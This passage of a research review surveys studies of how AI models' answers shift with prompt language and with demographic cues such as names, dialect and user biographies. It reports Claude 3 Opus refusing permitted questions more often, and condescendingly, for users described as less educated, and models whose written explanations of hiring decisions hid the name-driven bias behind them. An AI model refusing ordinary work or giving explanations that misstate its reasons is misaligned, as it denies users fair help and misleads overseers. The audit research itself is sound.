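The fifth study found the same pattern with questions that users had asked ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites. The sixth went beyond China to 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its national language. The less press freedom a country had, the more the models' answers in its language tended to favour its government, compared with their answers in English. For the countries with the freest press, answers in the national language were about as favourable as those in English, or slightly less so.

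### Which steps show a cause

Only the experiment on Llama 2 changed the training data, so only it shows directly that state-scripted text can change a model's answers. It does not show how much such text has changed commercial models. The experiment added the articles at the end of Llama 2's training, when new material tends to have more influence, whereas the training data of a commercial model mixes them with trillions of other words.

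The audits of commercial models changed the language of the prompt but not the question, so they show that language causes the difference in answers. They do not show that state media are the reason, because people who write in Chinese might be more favourable to China than people who write in English even without state involvement.

The 37-country comparison is correlational, and countries with little press freedom differ from the others in many ways, including how much text they put online. To check whether the models simply describe every government more favorably in some languages, Waight and colleagues asked about the United States and China in the same languages. The pattern did not appear, which rules out that explanation, but some other national difference could still explain part of the trend.

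The researchers acknowledge that no single study is decisive, but argue that state control of the media best explains all six together. This seems right for China, where they found the text in public training data, found that commercial models had memorized it, and ran an experiment that produced the predicted effect. For the other countries, their only evidence is the difference in answers.

### A control language

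The audits of questions about China compared only Chinese with English, so switching from English to any other language might have had a similar effect. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* by adding Portuguese. The current version of their study covers models from 2026, including GPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash.

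They also dealt with a problem that affects most opinion surveys, which is that some respondents agree with whatever they read. Each model saw a statement, for example that a formal US commitment to defend Taiwan would do more to preserve stability than to undermine it. It also saw the reverse, that the commitment would do more to undermine stability. The researchers converted each answer to a scale from −2 (most pro-China) to +2 (most pro-US). If a is the score for the original statement and r the score for the reverse, then

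net bias = (a + r) / 2

swing = |a − r| / 2

A model that agrees with both statements about Taiwan scores +1 and −1, for a net bias of 0 and a swing of 1. A model that agrees with the first and disagrees with the second scores +1 both times, for a net bias of 1 and a swing of 0. The method can distinguish models that would look the same if only their agreements were counted. Mistral Small and Qwen3.6 Plus both had a swing of 0.22, but Mistral's net bias was close to zero and Qwen's was −0.73.

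All 11 models gave more pro-China answers in Mandarin than in English, by an average of 0.84 points. In Portuguese, the average shift in the same direction was only 0.12 points, and it appeared in 8 of the 11 models, so most of the Mandarin effect is specific to Mandarin. The Mandarin shift was about as large as the 0.87-point gap between Chinese and American developers' models.

Portuguese is a fairly easy control because it shares an alphabet and much of its vocabulary with English. Arabic or Hindi would better show how much a language's distance from English matters. The study also uses only seven pairs of statements, so one slightly loaded Mandarin translation could noticeably change the average. Guey and colleagues call their results consistent with an effect of training data, but they did not test that explanation directly.

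### Swiss referendums in four languages

*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) largely avoids the translation problem. Before each national referendum, the Swiss government publishes an explanation in German, French, Italian and Romansh, a language with about 60,000 regular speakers. Barmettler gave models the official summaries of 48 proposals from 2021 to 2026 and told them to vote yes or no. The table shows five of the eight models in the main analysis.

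| Model | Same answer in all four languages | Yes votes: German | French | Italian | Romansh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.9% | 48% | 48% | 46% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.8% | 50% | 46% | 50% | 48% |
| Grok 4.20 | 83.3% | 6% | 17% | 10% | 13% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 58.3% | 65% | 54% | 94% | 58% |
| Mistral Large | 50.0% | 17% | 19% | 38% | 82% |

Mistral refused to answer 42% of the Romansh questions, so its 82% share of yes votes is based on about 28 answers. Counting the refusals as no votes would reduce that share to about 48%. Refusals do not explain Mistral's low consistency, because Barmettler excluded them from that calculation, which makes agreement more likely since fewer answers have to match.

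Grok's consistency is less impressive because it voted no on nearly everything. Given how often it voted yes in each language, its answers would match in all four languages 61% of the time by chance. For Claude, the figure is 13%.

GPT-5.4's consistency may not reflect a stable opinion either. In German, it agreed with the Swiss electorate on 97.9% of the proposals, possibly because it had memorized many of the results. If so, it was recalling facts, and strong models are usually consistent on well-known facts.

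Barmettler ran each prompt only once, so some of the inconsistency could be random variation between runs. Such variation is unlikely to explain most of Mistral's inconsistency. When Barmettler gave the models longer versions of the official text, they kept the same answer across all three versions on 81% to 96% of the proposals.

The models also did not seem to be adapting to local opinion. French-speaking and German-speaking Switzerland often vote differently, but the models' French and German answers were no more likely to differ on the proposals that divided the two regions. With 48 votes, the test could have missed a weak relationship, but the correlation was slightly negative.

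### Sixteen languages and fourteen topics

Mandarin moved every model in the same direction on US-China relations, but *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) found that languages had no general political leaning. It tested 11 models in 16 languages on 14 topics, such as immigration, gender and renewable energy, and the direction of the effect depended on the topic.

The researchers measured positions in free text. For each combination of model, language and topic, they had the model write ten passages in favour of a position, ten against it, and ten neutral ones. They converted the passages into vectors and trained a simple classifier to tell the passages in favour from those against. They then used the classifier to place the neutral passages between −1 and +1, and called the average of these scores the neutral point.

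Differences between prompts with the same model, language and topic accounted for 88% of the variation in scores. These prompts differed in genre, wording and the aspect of the topic they asked about. Model, language and topic explained the other 12%. Of this explained part, 62% involved language, 26% was due to the topic alone, and 12% involved the choice of model. The main conclusion, that language matters about five times as much as the model, therefore applies only to the small part of the variation that model, language and topic explain.

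Language alone accounted for 1.0% of the total variation, and the interaction between language and topic accounted for 6.4%. Without the topic, knowing that a prompt is in Greek, for example, does very little to help predict which way the text will lean.

The pattern was similar across models: the average of ten models predicted the eleventh with a correlation of 0.61. Amayuelas and colleagues take this as evidence that the pattern is not specific to one developer, but they acknowledge that the translation could also have produced it. All 11 models received the same prompts, which Claude Opus 4.7 had translated once. If the Thai phrase for "environmental policies" sounds more radical than the English one, all the models might respond to it similarly. Repeating the test with a second, independent translation would show how much of the pattern remains.

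The neutral point is also measured relative to the one-sided passages that the model itself writes for each side. If a model writes a stronger argument for a position in Arabic than in English, an equally neutral passage will land closer to the opposing side in Arabic. A change in the neutral point can therefore come from the one-sided passages as well as the neutral ones.

### Why one study found almost no effect

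In *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025) report only marginal differences between languages. They gave four models descriptions of historical disputes, each with two countries' views of the event. The models could choose either view, call both correct, or call both wrong. The table shows how many of the 14 disputes between the United States and China each model decided in favour of each side.

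| Model | English prompt: US | English prompt: China | Chinese prompt: US | Chinese prompt: China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 11 | 3 | 8 | 6 |
| GigaChat-Max | 10 | 2 | 7 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 4 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 3 | 6 | 4 |

These differences look sizeable, but they go in both directions. In Chinese, GPT-4o-mini's lead for the United States fell from eight disputes to two, while Qwen and Llama moved towards the American side. With 14 disputes and models that can change their answers between runs, the data can neither establish a language effect nor rule one out.

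The design of Salnikov and colleagues' study may also have made a language effect less likely. They put both countries' arguments in the prompt and used Google Translate to translate it into the other languages, so the model could judge the same arguments in every language. Waight and colleagues asked open questions, so the model had to supply the content itself, and Chinese and English training data contain very different accounts of China's leaders.

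The same reasoning could help explain why several models were fairly consistent on Swiss referendums, where the official summary supplied the facts. It cannot fully explain the results, because Mistral and Llama were inconsistent even with the same summaries. The studies also differ in their models, topics and scoring. Researchers could test the explanation directly by asking models the same questions in several languages, with and without background text.

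### Should a model answer alike in every language?

The Swiss referendums show why someone might want a model to give the same answer in every language. Barmettler points out that one citizen can ask about one proposal in two national languages and get different answers. This is a problem even if neither answer is wrong, because all Swiss citizens vote on the same law. Language is also a weak clue to a user's political views, just as it is to where the user lives. If Waight and colleagues are right, a model that follows the Chinese text it learned from will partly repeat what the Chinese government wanted people to read.

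The opposing view is that no answer is culturally neutral, so giving everyone the same answer would impose one culture's values on the rest. Those would probably be the values common in English text, because so much of the training data is in English. Someone who asks in Chinese how to settle a quarrel with their parents may reasonably want advice that takes Chinese family life into account. Zhang and Lu told Dolan that users can get answers better suited to a situation by choosing the language carefully.

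They also mentioned that users can state the cultural context in the prompt, which weakens the case for adapting to language alone. An insurance company that wants a slogan for Chinese customers can say so in English, and a Chinese speaker in Vancouver can say where she lives. For personal advice, it can still be reasonable to use language as a first guess at the user's culture.

For contested political questions, the case for consistency is stronger. A model can describe the same facts and the same range of opinions in every language, including which views are common in which countries, without choosing between them. But making the answers match would not be enough. A developer could do that by translating every question into English first, but Waight and colleagues note that this would hide the differences between languages without removing their cause. In their experiment, the scripted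 Chinese news also changed Llama's English answers.

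## How demographic cues change answers

A user's first name, saved profile or earlier conversations can give a chatbot demographic cues. To test whether these cues change its answers, researchers have borrowed a method from studies of job discrimination.

### The audit design

In a 2004 study, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers thousands of fictitious job applications. Applications with white-sounding names, such as Emily or Greg, received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names, such as Lakisha or Jamal. Because the researchers had assigned the names, differences in applicants' abilities could not explain the gap.

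An audit of a language model works the same way. The researcher keeps a request fixed, changes only the cue, and compares the outcomes. Let Y(x, c) be the outcome of request x with cue c, for example 1 if the model recommends an interview and 0 if it doesn't. The effect of replacing cue b with cue a is

δ(x) = E[Y(x, a)] − E[Y(x, b)]

where E is the average over repeated runs. An employer who received the same application twenty times would notice, but a model starts afresh with each request, so researchers can measure both averages as precisely as their budget allows.

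The formula shows whether the cue changed the outcome, but not whether the change was wrong, so most audits use requests for which race or sex should make no difference.

It also matters whose identity the cue suggests. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes fairness towards the user from fairness towards a person the model is judging. A woman who asks what salary to request is a user. If an employer pastes her application into a chatbot, she is the person being judged and may never see the answer. A user might welcome some personalisation, but a job applicant has little reason to want her name to affect the decision.

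### First names in ChatGPT

Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI generated new replies to the opening messages of real ChatGPT conversations, varying the first name in the user's profile. They tested six models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1-preview, and sorted many of the requests into 66 common tasks. For most of these tasks, the user's name should not affect the substance of the reply.

GPT-4o graded GPT-4o-mini's replies on criteria such as accuracy and clarity, and the grades did not differ significantly by the user's gender or race. The replies were also checked for harmful stereotypes. One request asked for project ideas for "ECE", which could mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. Suggesting education projects to a woman and engineering projects to a man would count as a stereotype.

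Such a pair can also arise by chance. If the model picks each meaning half the time whatever the name, 25% of pairs will fit the stereotype and another 25% will reverse it. Eloundou and colleagues therefore subtract one rate from the other:

net rate = P(stereotype) − P(reverse stereotype)

In a random sample of conversations, the net rate was below 0.1% for every model. It was highest in open-ended tasks and exceeded 2% when GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote stories, but for the newer models it stayed below 1% in every task. These effects were mostly not noise, because chance alone would make stereotypes and reverse stereotypes equally common, and across tasks reverse stereotypes were only about a tenth as common in GPT-4o-mini's replies.

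The results for race are less certain. The grading model's ratings correlated with people's ratings at 0.86 for gender stereotypes, but only 0.34 for stereotypes about Hispanic users. The effect of a name can also depend on the wording of the request. Changing "5" to "some" in the ECE request eliminated the difference between the two names.

### Advice after different conversations

Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, used earlier conversations as the cue. They placed about 8,000 real chatbot conversations, with 1,396 people whose age, gender and ethnicity were on record, before the same questions and compared the answers from Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B. The questions included whether to see a doctor about a symptom, whether an employer may track an employee's phone, and what starting salary to expect for a given job. The answers should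 not have depended on the user's identity, and a doctor checked this for the medical questions.

Llama 3's answers to Black and White users differed significantly on a little under half of the medical questions. For some groups and subjects, answers differed significantly on more than half of the questions. But the average differences were small, and the largest average gap in recommended salary between the ethnic and gender groups was just over $400.

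The cues led to more favorable answers for some groups on some subjects and less favorable answers on others. Both models recommended slightly lower salaries to non-White users but were more likely to advise most non-White groups to seek medical care. Llama 3 recommended higher salaries to women than to men, but both models were less likely to tell women that they qualified for government benefits. Older users received lower salary recommendations and less encouragement to see a doctor.

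Sampling noise can't explain the differences on yes-or-no questions, because Kearney and colleagues compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" directly. Chance would make about 5% of the questions appear statistically significant, far fewer than half. But each comparison uses thousands of conversations, so even a change of a percentage point or two may be significant, though it would rarely alter the answer a user sees. The researchers also chose the medical and legal questions on which each model was most uncertain, so they would probably have found fewer differences on ordinary questions.

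The cue was also broader than the title suggests. People in different groups may have discussed different topics, and some may have stated their identity outright. Most of the Black participants were from Africa, so a difference between Black and White users could partly reflect where they lived.

*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) later avoided this last problem by using only conversations with people in the United States. It used the same set of questions and tested GPT-5.2 and two small open models. When the cue was a first name or an earlier conversation, answers to Black and White users usually showed little or no average difference. Dialect and stated race produced a gap more often.

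### Equal averages, different answers

Kearney and colleagues found many significant differences on individual questions but small differences on average. As with different wordings of a prompt, changes in opposite directions can cancel out. Here is an invented example with two groups of users:

| Question | Chance of "yes", group A | Chance of "yes", group B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 50% | +20 |
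| 2 | 40% | 60% | −20 |
| 3 | 55% | 45% | +10 |
| 4 | 35% | 45% | −10 |
| Average | 50% | 50% | 0 |

Members of group A who ask question 2 are much less likely to get a "yes", and it doesn't help them that others in their group do better on question 1. Averaging the two questions hides this difference and shows perfect parity. Kearney and colleagues therefore report both "bias", a consistent difference across all the questions, and "sensitivity", the share of questions with a significant difference in either direction.

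Another solution is to average the absolute differences, which gives 15 points in the example. This measure needs the usual correction for run-to-run noise. If a model says "yes" half the time whatever the cue, running each question 20 times with each cue will still give an average absolute difference of about 13 points.

The null result from Tonneau and colleagues does not seem to come from differences on individual questions cancelling out. They measured how far each cue moved the answer to each question from the answer without a cue. For names and earlier conversations, the changes for Black and White users had a correlation of about 0.99, so the cues changed the answers to individual questions in almost the same way for both groups. These figures average over many names and conversations, so a particular name could still have an unusual effect.

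People within a group also write differently from one another. In *Prompt Fairness*, Zhong, Teku and Tandon (2025) separate the variation in answers within a group from the divergence between groups. On their measure, the divergence was typically 0.14 to 0.22 and reached 0.28. But a language model wrote the prompts in each group's supposed style, and some are close to caricature. For example, one film review in the style of a "black male" includes "fo shizzle". The measured divergence may therefore reflect prompts that few real users would write.

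### Users described as less educated or non-native

Models from 2024 showed some of the clearest harm to users. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) placed a short biography of the user before multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions, varying the user's education, command of English and country of origin. The correct option doesn't depend on the user's education, though education might be a good reason to explain an answer more simply.

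On the misconceptions test, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B were significantly less accurate for less educated users and for non-native speakers than when the prompt contained no biography. On the science questions, the drops in accuracy were smaller and not always significant. The largest drop was for less educated non-native speakers.

The models differed more in how often they refused to answer:

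| Model | Refusals without a biography | Refusals for less educated, non-native users |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.61% | almost 11% |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.95% | 1.83% |
| GPT-4 | 0.19% | 0.03% |

The results come from four runs, and Claude's increase of about 7 points is much larger than expected from noise over so many questions. Poole-Dayan and colleagues judged about 44% of Claude's refusals to less educated users condescending, patronising or mocking. Claude sometimes refused to answer questions about nuclear power, anatomy or the September 11 attacks for less educated users from Iran or Russia, although it answered the same questions for other users.

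Claude sometimes replied in broken English, which suggests that it may have treated the biography partly as a role to play. That would be a different fault from giving worse answers because of bias against the user. The biographies may have encouraged this, because a language model wrote most of them and some exaggerate. The control prompt had no biography instead of a neutral one, but there were few losses in accuracy for highly educated users, so a biography alone did not usually lower accuracy.

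Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings may be partly responsible, since raters who don't know a subject may prefer answers that confirm their own beliefs. They did not test this explanation. Their results also need a new test before they can be applied to current models.

### Job applicants

Early audits of model decisions used short, artificial cases. In 2023 Tamkin and colleagues asked a model to make decisions about hiring, credit and similar matters, and varied the person's demographic details. Eloundou and colleagues report that women had an advantage of about 0.3 in log-odds, enough to raise a 50% chance of a favourable decision to about 57%. Telling the model not to discriminate removed most of the difference.

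Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether such instructions still work when the prompt looks more like a real hiring task. They used real résumés for information technology jobs and changed only the names, to suggest a Black or white man or woman. Every prompt told the model not to discriminate. In the simple version of the task, each of the four open models recommended Black and white candidates for interviews at rates less than 2 percentage points apart.

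The gaps grew when Karvonen and Marks added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture. With details about Meta, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points, while GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking these commercial models to reason first removed their gaps, but the gaps returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

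Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Bertrand and Mullainathan found the opposite among employers, but this is still discrimination, because two people with the same résumé received different decisions. The gap persisted after Karvonen and Marks deleted a possible cause, the language about diversity in Meta's description of its culture.

The simple task partly controls for noise, since the same models showed much smaller gaps on it. The effect still depends heavily on the setting. Karvonen and Marks cite a large study by An and colleagues that included job descriptions and locations and found differences of only 1 to 2%. An audit of one hiring prompt is therefore a poor guide to the results of a different prompt, even with the same model.

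The models' written explanations did not reveal the bias, which appeared only in comparisons of the same résumé under different names. For 63 résumés, changing the race or gender signal changed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision, but none of its explanations mentioned race or gender. They gave ordinary comments about skills and experience.

Removing names might not solve this. Some open models also favoured anonymous applicants in alumni groups from Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those from Georgetown or Emory. Suppressing the models' internal signal for race greatly reduced the gap, which suggests that race was at least part of the cause, although a college can also suggest other things about an applicant, such as academic focus.

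### Patients

Medical audits are harder to judge because a patient's background can be relevant. A doctor may have good reason to keep a homeless patient in hospital longer, but a patient's income should not determine whether a scan is medically necessary.

In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025, Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), they repeated each case with 32 patient backgrounds, keeping the clinical details the same, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations.

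*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises results showing that the models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. It reports that the models recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often for LGBTQIA+ groups as for other groups. They recommended advanced imaging more often for high-income patients.

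Recommending more care can harm the patient. An unnecessary invasive procedure carries risks, and a psychiatric referral for someone with a physical complaint can delay the right treatment. For poorer patients, the more obvious danger is missing a scan they need. The patterns appeared in all nine models and remained after a correction for multiple comparisons, so they are unlikely to be random variation. Clinical guidelines did not justify them.

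*Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three Chinese models and found that the size and kind of bias depended on both the model and the task. Qwen, for example, more often recommended transferring uninsured patients and rated women's need for pain medication lower.

### Dialect in the text a model judges

Dialect can reveal a person's background even when the prompt doesn't state it. The best-known studies of dialect ask a model to judge someone whose words appear in the prompt, which is different from testing how a chatbot treats its user, though they are often cited as evidence of that.

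Sociolinguists have long studied attitudes to dialect with the matched-guise technique, in which people hear recordings in different dialects and rate the speakers. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, adapted it for models in work that also appeared in *Nature*. They gave each model a prompt such as "A person who says [text] tends to be" and measured the probability of words such as "lazy" or "intelligent" as the next word. For n pairs of texts with the same meaning, the association of a word w with African American English is

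q(w) = (1/n) Σ_i log( P(w | text i in African American English) / P(w | text i in standard English) )

A positive value means the dialect makes the word more likely. The researchers used 2,019 tweets in African American English with standard English translations, along with unmatched tweets in each dialect. They tested 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

African American English made words such as "lazy", "dirty" and "rude" more likely, and led the models to assign speakers to less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was something the defendant had said, the models convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used standard English. When defendants were described as murderers, the models chose the death penalty over life imprisonment for 27.7% of those who used African American English and 22.8% of those who used standard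 English.

These comparisons use the models' probabilities, so sampling noise has little influence. But the main figures combine the matched and unmatched tweets, and the unmatched ones may differ in subject as well as dialect. Hofmann and colleagues report that the two sets gave consistent results. Most of the models were already old in 2024, and none is a good guide to the size of the effect today.

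Dialect still affects the answers of newer models. In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) tested ten models, including GPT-5 Mini, on seven German dialects. Each prompt described two writers, one using dialect and one using standard German, and asked the model to match each writer to one of two options. In one task, for example, the model had to assign one writer to a recruitment stall for psychiatrists and the other to a stall for farmworkers.

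A score of 1 means every decision followed the stereotype of dialect speakers, and 0 means the decisions were evenly split. GPT-5 Mini scored 0.91 on the education tasks, so about 95% of its decisions followed the stereotype. Of 120 combinations of model, trait and type of cue in these decision tasks, 117 showed significant bias. Within each model family, the larger model was usually more biased.

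Random variation would push the scores towards 0, so it cannot explain these results. To check whether the models were simply reacting to unusual spelling, the researchers corrupted about half the words in the standard German texts and repeated a test that matched adjectives to the writers. Except on friendliness, the models showed more bias against real dialect than against the corrupted text.

The design produces more extreme scores than a realistic decision would. The model has to send one writer to each stall and has almost no other information about them, so even a slight preference can decide every case. A score of 0.91 therefore does not mean that a qualified psychiatrist who writes in Bavarian would nearly always lose the job.

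In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) measured how much seeing two versions of a tweet together affects models' dialect bias. They asked Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini to rate each tweet in Hofmann and colleagues' 2,019 pairs for 12 traits on a five-point scale. Even when the models saw the tweets separately, they generally gave the standard English versions higher ratings for good traits and lower ratings for bad ones. The gaps usually widened when the models saw both versions together. For DeepSeek-V3, the average effect size rose by about 52%.

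For each tweet and trait, Kondapally and colleagues took the most common rating from five runs, which reduces noise. They also report the average absolute difference between ratings. Noise alone can make this average positive, so the consistent direction of the differences is better evidence of bias. When the models rated tweets separately, the effects were largest for articulation, incoherence and lack of sophistication, which describe the writing as much as the writer, and smallest for determination.

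Dialect also affects replies when the user writes in it. In *PARSE*, Lacalamita (2026) rewrote film recommendation requests and privacy questions in different dialects and tested them on three small or older models. The rewritten film requests led to higher-rated but more generic recommendations. Typing errors also changed the recommendations, while minor grammatical changes had little effect, so some of the dialect effect may be a general response to non-standard text. More generic recommendations do not look like successful adaptation to a user's tastes, which could have justified the change.

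### Why models can pass explicit tests and still react to dialect

Hofmann and colleagues found opposite results when they named a group explicitly and when they implied it through dialect. The words GPT-4 associated most strongly with African Americans included "brilliant" and "intelligent", but the words it associated most strongly with text in African American English included "suspicious" and "aggressive".

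Training on human feedback may explain part of this difference. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which had no such training, with GPT-3.5, which did. On a favourability scale from −2 to 2, the average score of the words for explicit mentions of African Americans rose from −0.22 in GPT-3 to 1.05 in GPT-3.5. For dialect, it rose only from −1.15 to −1.03, which could easily be chance. The two models also differed in other ways, but the result is consistent with developers and raters training the model to avoid insults to a named race, while few of them notice when it judges a speaker more harshly for dialect features such as verb forms.

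Training on human feedback may increase some differences between dialects. Lacalamita cites work by Mire and colleagues in which reward models, which score possible replies during training, gave lower scores to text in African American English than to equivalent text in standard English. In a study by Ryan and colleagues, training on human feedback improved performance most for US English, and the gap between varieties of English grew from about 1% to as much as 17.1%.

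In Bui and colleagues' decision tasks, the bias was usually stronger when the prompt said that a person wrote in dialect than when it showed the dialect. This seems to contradict the idea that explicit cues are safer. Kondapally and colleagues found the same for two of their three models in side-by-side comparisons of tweets. But these studies named a dialect, whereas Hofmann and colleagues named a race. Models may have learned to avoid biased answers when a prompt says "African American" but not when it says "Bavarian dialect".

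## Whether different cues measure the same thing

Most audits of demographic bias use a single cue, such as a first name, and report the result as an effect of race or gender. This assumes that another cue for the same group would give a similar result. Tonneau and colleagues tested this assumption with 14.8 million prompts on Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2, and found that it often fails.

### Comparing the effects of two cues

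The requests were health, salary and legal questions based on those of Kearney and colleagues. For most cues, the researchers added text before the request, either a line of saved "memory" giving the user's name or stated identity, or an earlier conversation between a chatbot and a person from the group. To signal dialect, they changed the request itself, so that "I have had unexplained weight loss" became "I done had unexplained weight loss". GPT-5 nano wrote the dialect versions, and a native speaker of African American English checked them.

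For each request x, Tonneau and colleagues took the average answer with cue c and subtracted the average answer without any cue:

shift_c(x) = Ȳ_c(x) − Ȳ_0(x)

They then correlated the shifts from two cues across thousands of requests. A correlation near 1 means that both cues raise the same answers and lower the same answers.

| Comparison | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Names from two different lists | 0.99 |
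| Conversations from two different collections | 0.92 |
| Names and stated identity | 0.84 |
| Conversations and other cues | 0.70 |
| Dialect and other cues | 0.49 |
| Black and White users, same cue | 0.98 |
| Same group, different cues | 0.66 |

The three lists of names barely overlapped but had almost identical effects. The effects of different kinds of cue were much less similar. Changing the kind of cue also changed the answers more than changing the demographic group did.

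Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, seem to contradict this. They compared six cues on seven models, collecting 10.5 million responses, and found correlations of 0.91 to 0.96 between cues. But they correlated the answers themselves instead of the shifts. An invented example with four questions shows how much this matters:

| Question | Chance of "yes", no cue | Cue A | Cue B | Shift A | Shift B |
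|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 95% | 85% | +5 | −5 |
| 2 | 70% | 65% | 75% | −5 | +5 |
| 3 | 30% | 35% | 25% | +5 | −5 |
| 4 | 10% | 5% | 15% | −5 | +5 |

Both cues leave the questions in the same order, so the rank correlation that Weeber and colleagues used would be 1. The correlation between the shifts is −1, because the cues have opposite effects on every question. Alarming symptoms get more "yes" answers than mild ones whatever the cue, and this is enough to produce a high correlation between answers.

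Correlating shifts has a weakness too, since every shift is measured from the same no-cue answer. GPT-5.2 answered each request without a cue only once. Suppose it answers "yes" to a request 70% of the time, whether or not the request includes a name. If the single no-cue answer is "yes", the shift is about −30 points for every list of names, and if it is "no", the shift is about +70 points. The shifts for two lists would then correlate almost perfectly even though names had no effect. The two open models answered each request without a cue three times, which reduces the problem.

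The correlation for dialect is biased downward, because each request had only one dialect version but 100 Black names from each list, which makes the dialect averages much noisier. If no cue had any effect, noise alone would produce a correlation of about 0.71 between dialect and names. The observed average of 0.49 is lower, so dialect probably does change different answers than names do, but some of the gap between 0.99 and 0.49 comes from the difference in the number of runs.

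### Racial gaps that change direction

Tonneau and colleagues measured bias by dividing the average outcome for Black users by the average for White users, separately for each cue, in nine combinations of three tasks and three models. In eight of the nine, at least one cue favoured Black users and another favoured White users, with 95% confidence intervals that did not overlap. By the same criterion, the direction of gender bias also differed between cues in eight combinations.

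Many of these reversals are small. For GPT-5.2's salary advice, the ratio ranged from 0.999 to 1.018 depending on the cue. On a salary of $90,000, the gap would range from $90 in favour of White users to $1,620 in favour of Black users. The test for a reversal also requires only that the two intervals don't overlap, not that each gap differs clearly from zero. GPT-5.2's legal advice is a stronger example of a reversal, with ratios from 0.96 to 1.02.

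For each combination, Tonneau and colleagues then took the direction that most cues gave and counted how often a single cue led to a different conclusion. This happened in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender. But the majority is not necessarily right. The cues that differed from it most often, dialect and earlier conversations, are closer to real use than a line stating the user's race.

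Run-to-run noise does not explain why average answers differ between cues. When Tonneau and colleagues sent GPT-5.2 a sample of the prompts five times each, the share of health questions answered "yes" ranged from 72% to 92% across eight conditions, while the largest standard deviation between repeats was 1.3 points. But the racial gaps are much smaller than these differences, so noise matters more for them.

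Weeber and colleagues found that the cue also determines whether an audit finds any gap. They tested 24 combinations of task and demographic attribute. Names in the system prompt produced a significant difference between groups in 1 combination, real conversations in 9, and users stating their identity in 20. Another cue gave exactly the same pattern of differences as the conversations did in only 2 of those 9. However, they used only five names or conversations per group and treated every response as a separate observation, so one unusual conversation could make a whole group look different.

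Different cues for age gave conflicting results. When users stated their age, the models in this study recommended salaries up to $5,000 higher for older people and more often advised them to see a doctor. Kearney and colleagues used earlier conversations as the cue and found that models recommended lower salaries to older people and were less likely to encourage them to see a doctor. The two studies used slightly different models and questions. A stated age is also information that a model might reasonably use, since an older applicant may have more experience and an older patient may face greater risks.

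### What the model infers from a cue

One reason for the disagreement is that some cues hardly suggest the intended group to the model. Tonneau and colleagues showed each model the prompts with Black cues and asked it to classify the user as Black, White or unknown. The table shows how often each model answered "Black".

| Cue | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated race | 99.4% | 65.1% | 99.3% |
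| Dialect | 14.5% | 0.0% | 9.7% |
| Names, three lists | 4.7–11.2% | 0.0% | 8.6–35.6% |
| Earlier conversations | 0.1–1.7% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

If an audit uses earlier conversations to signal race and finds no racial gap, the model may not have connected those conversations with race. The result therefore doesn't show that race has no effect on the model's answers.

GPT-5.2 inferred that the user was Black four times as often with one list of names as with another, but the two lists had almost identical effects on its answers. Most of that shared effect therefore probably comes from something other than race, such as the presence of a memory line in the prompt, or from the no-cue answer that both lists are compared with.

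### What else a cue changes

Cues also differ in length, style and subject. Without a cue, the requests averaged 42 words and read at about a sixth-grade level, according to a formula based on word and sentence length. Adding an earlier conversation raised the average to between 182 and 288 words and the reading level by about five grades. Using dialect left the length unchanged and lowered the reading level by 0.65 grades.

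Tonneau and colleagues used a regression to separate the effects of reading level, the race the model inferred and the race the cue was meant to convey. Reading level had a significant effect in all nine combinations of task and model. GPT-5.2 recommended a salary $254 lower for each additional grade of reading level, so the extra grades from an earlier conversation would lower the salary by $1,150 to $1,300. It recommended $1,239 more when it inferred that the user was Black rather than White, and $238 more when the cue was meant to convey that the user was Black rather than White. The effect of inferred race on salary was no longer statistically significant once the regression included other features, such as length and sentiment.

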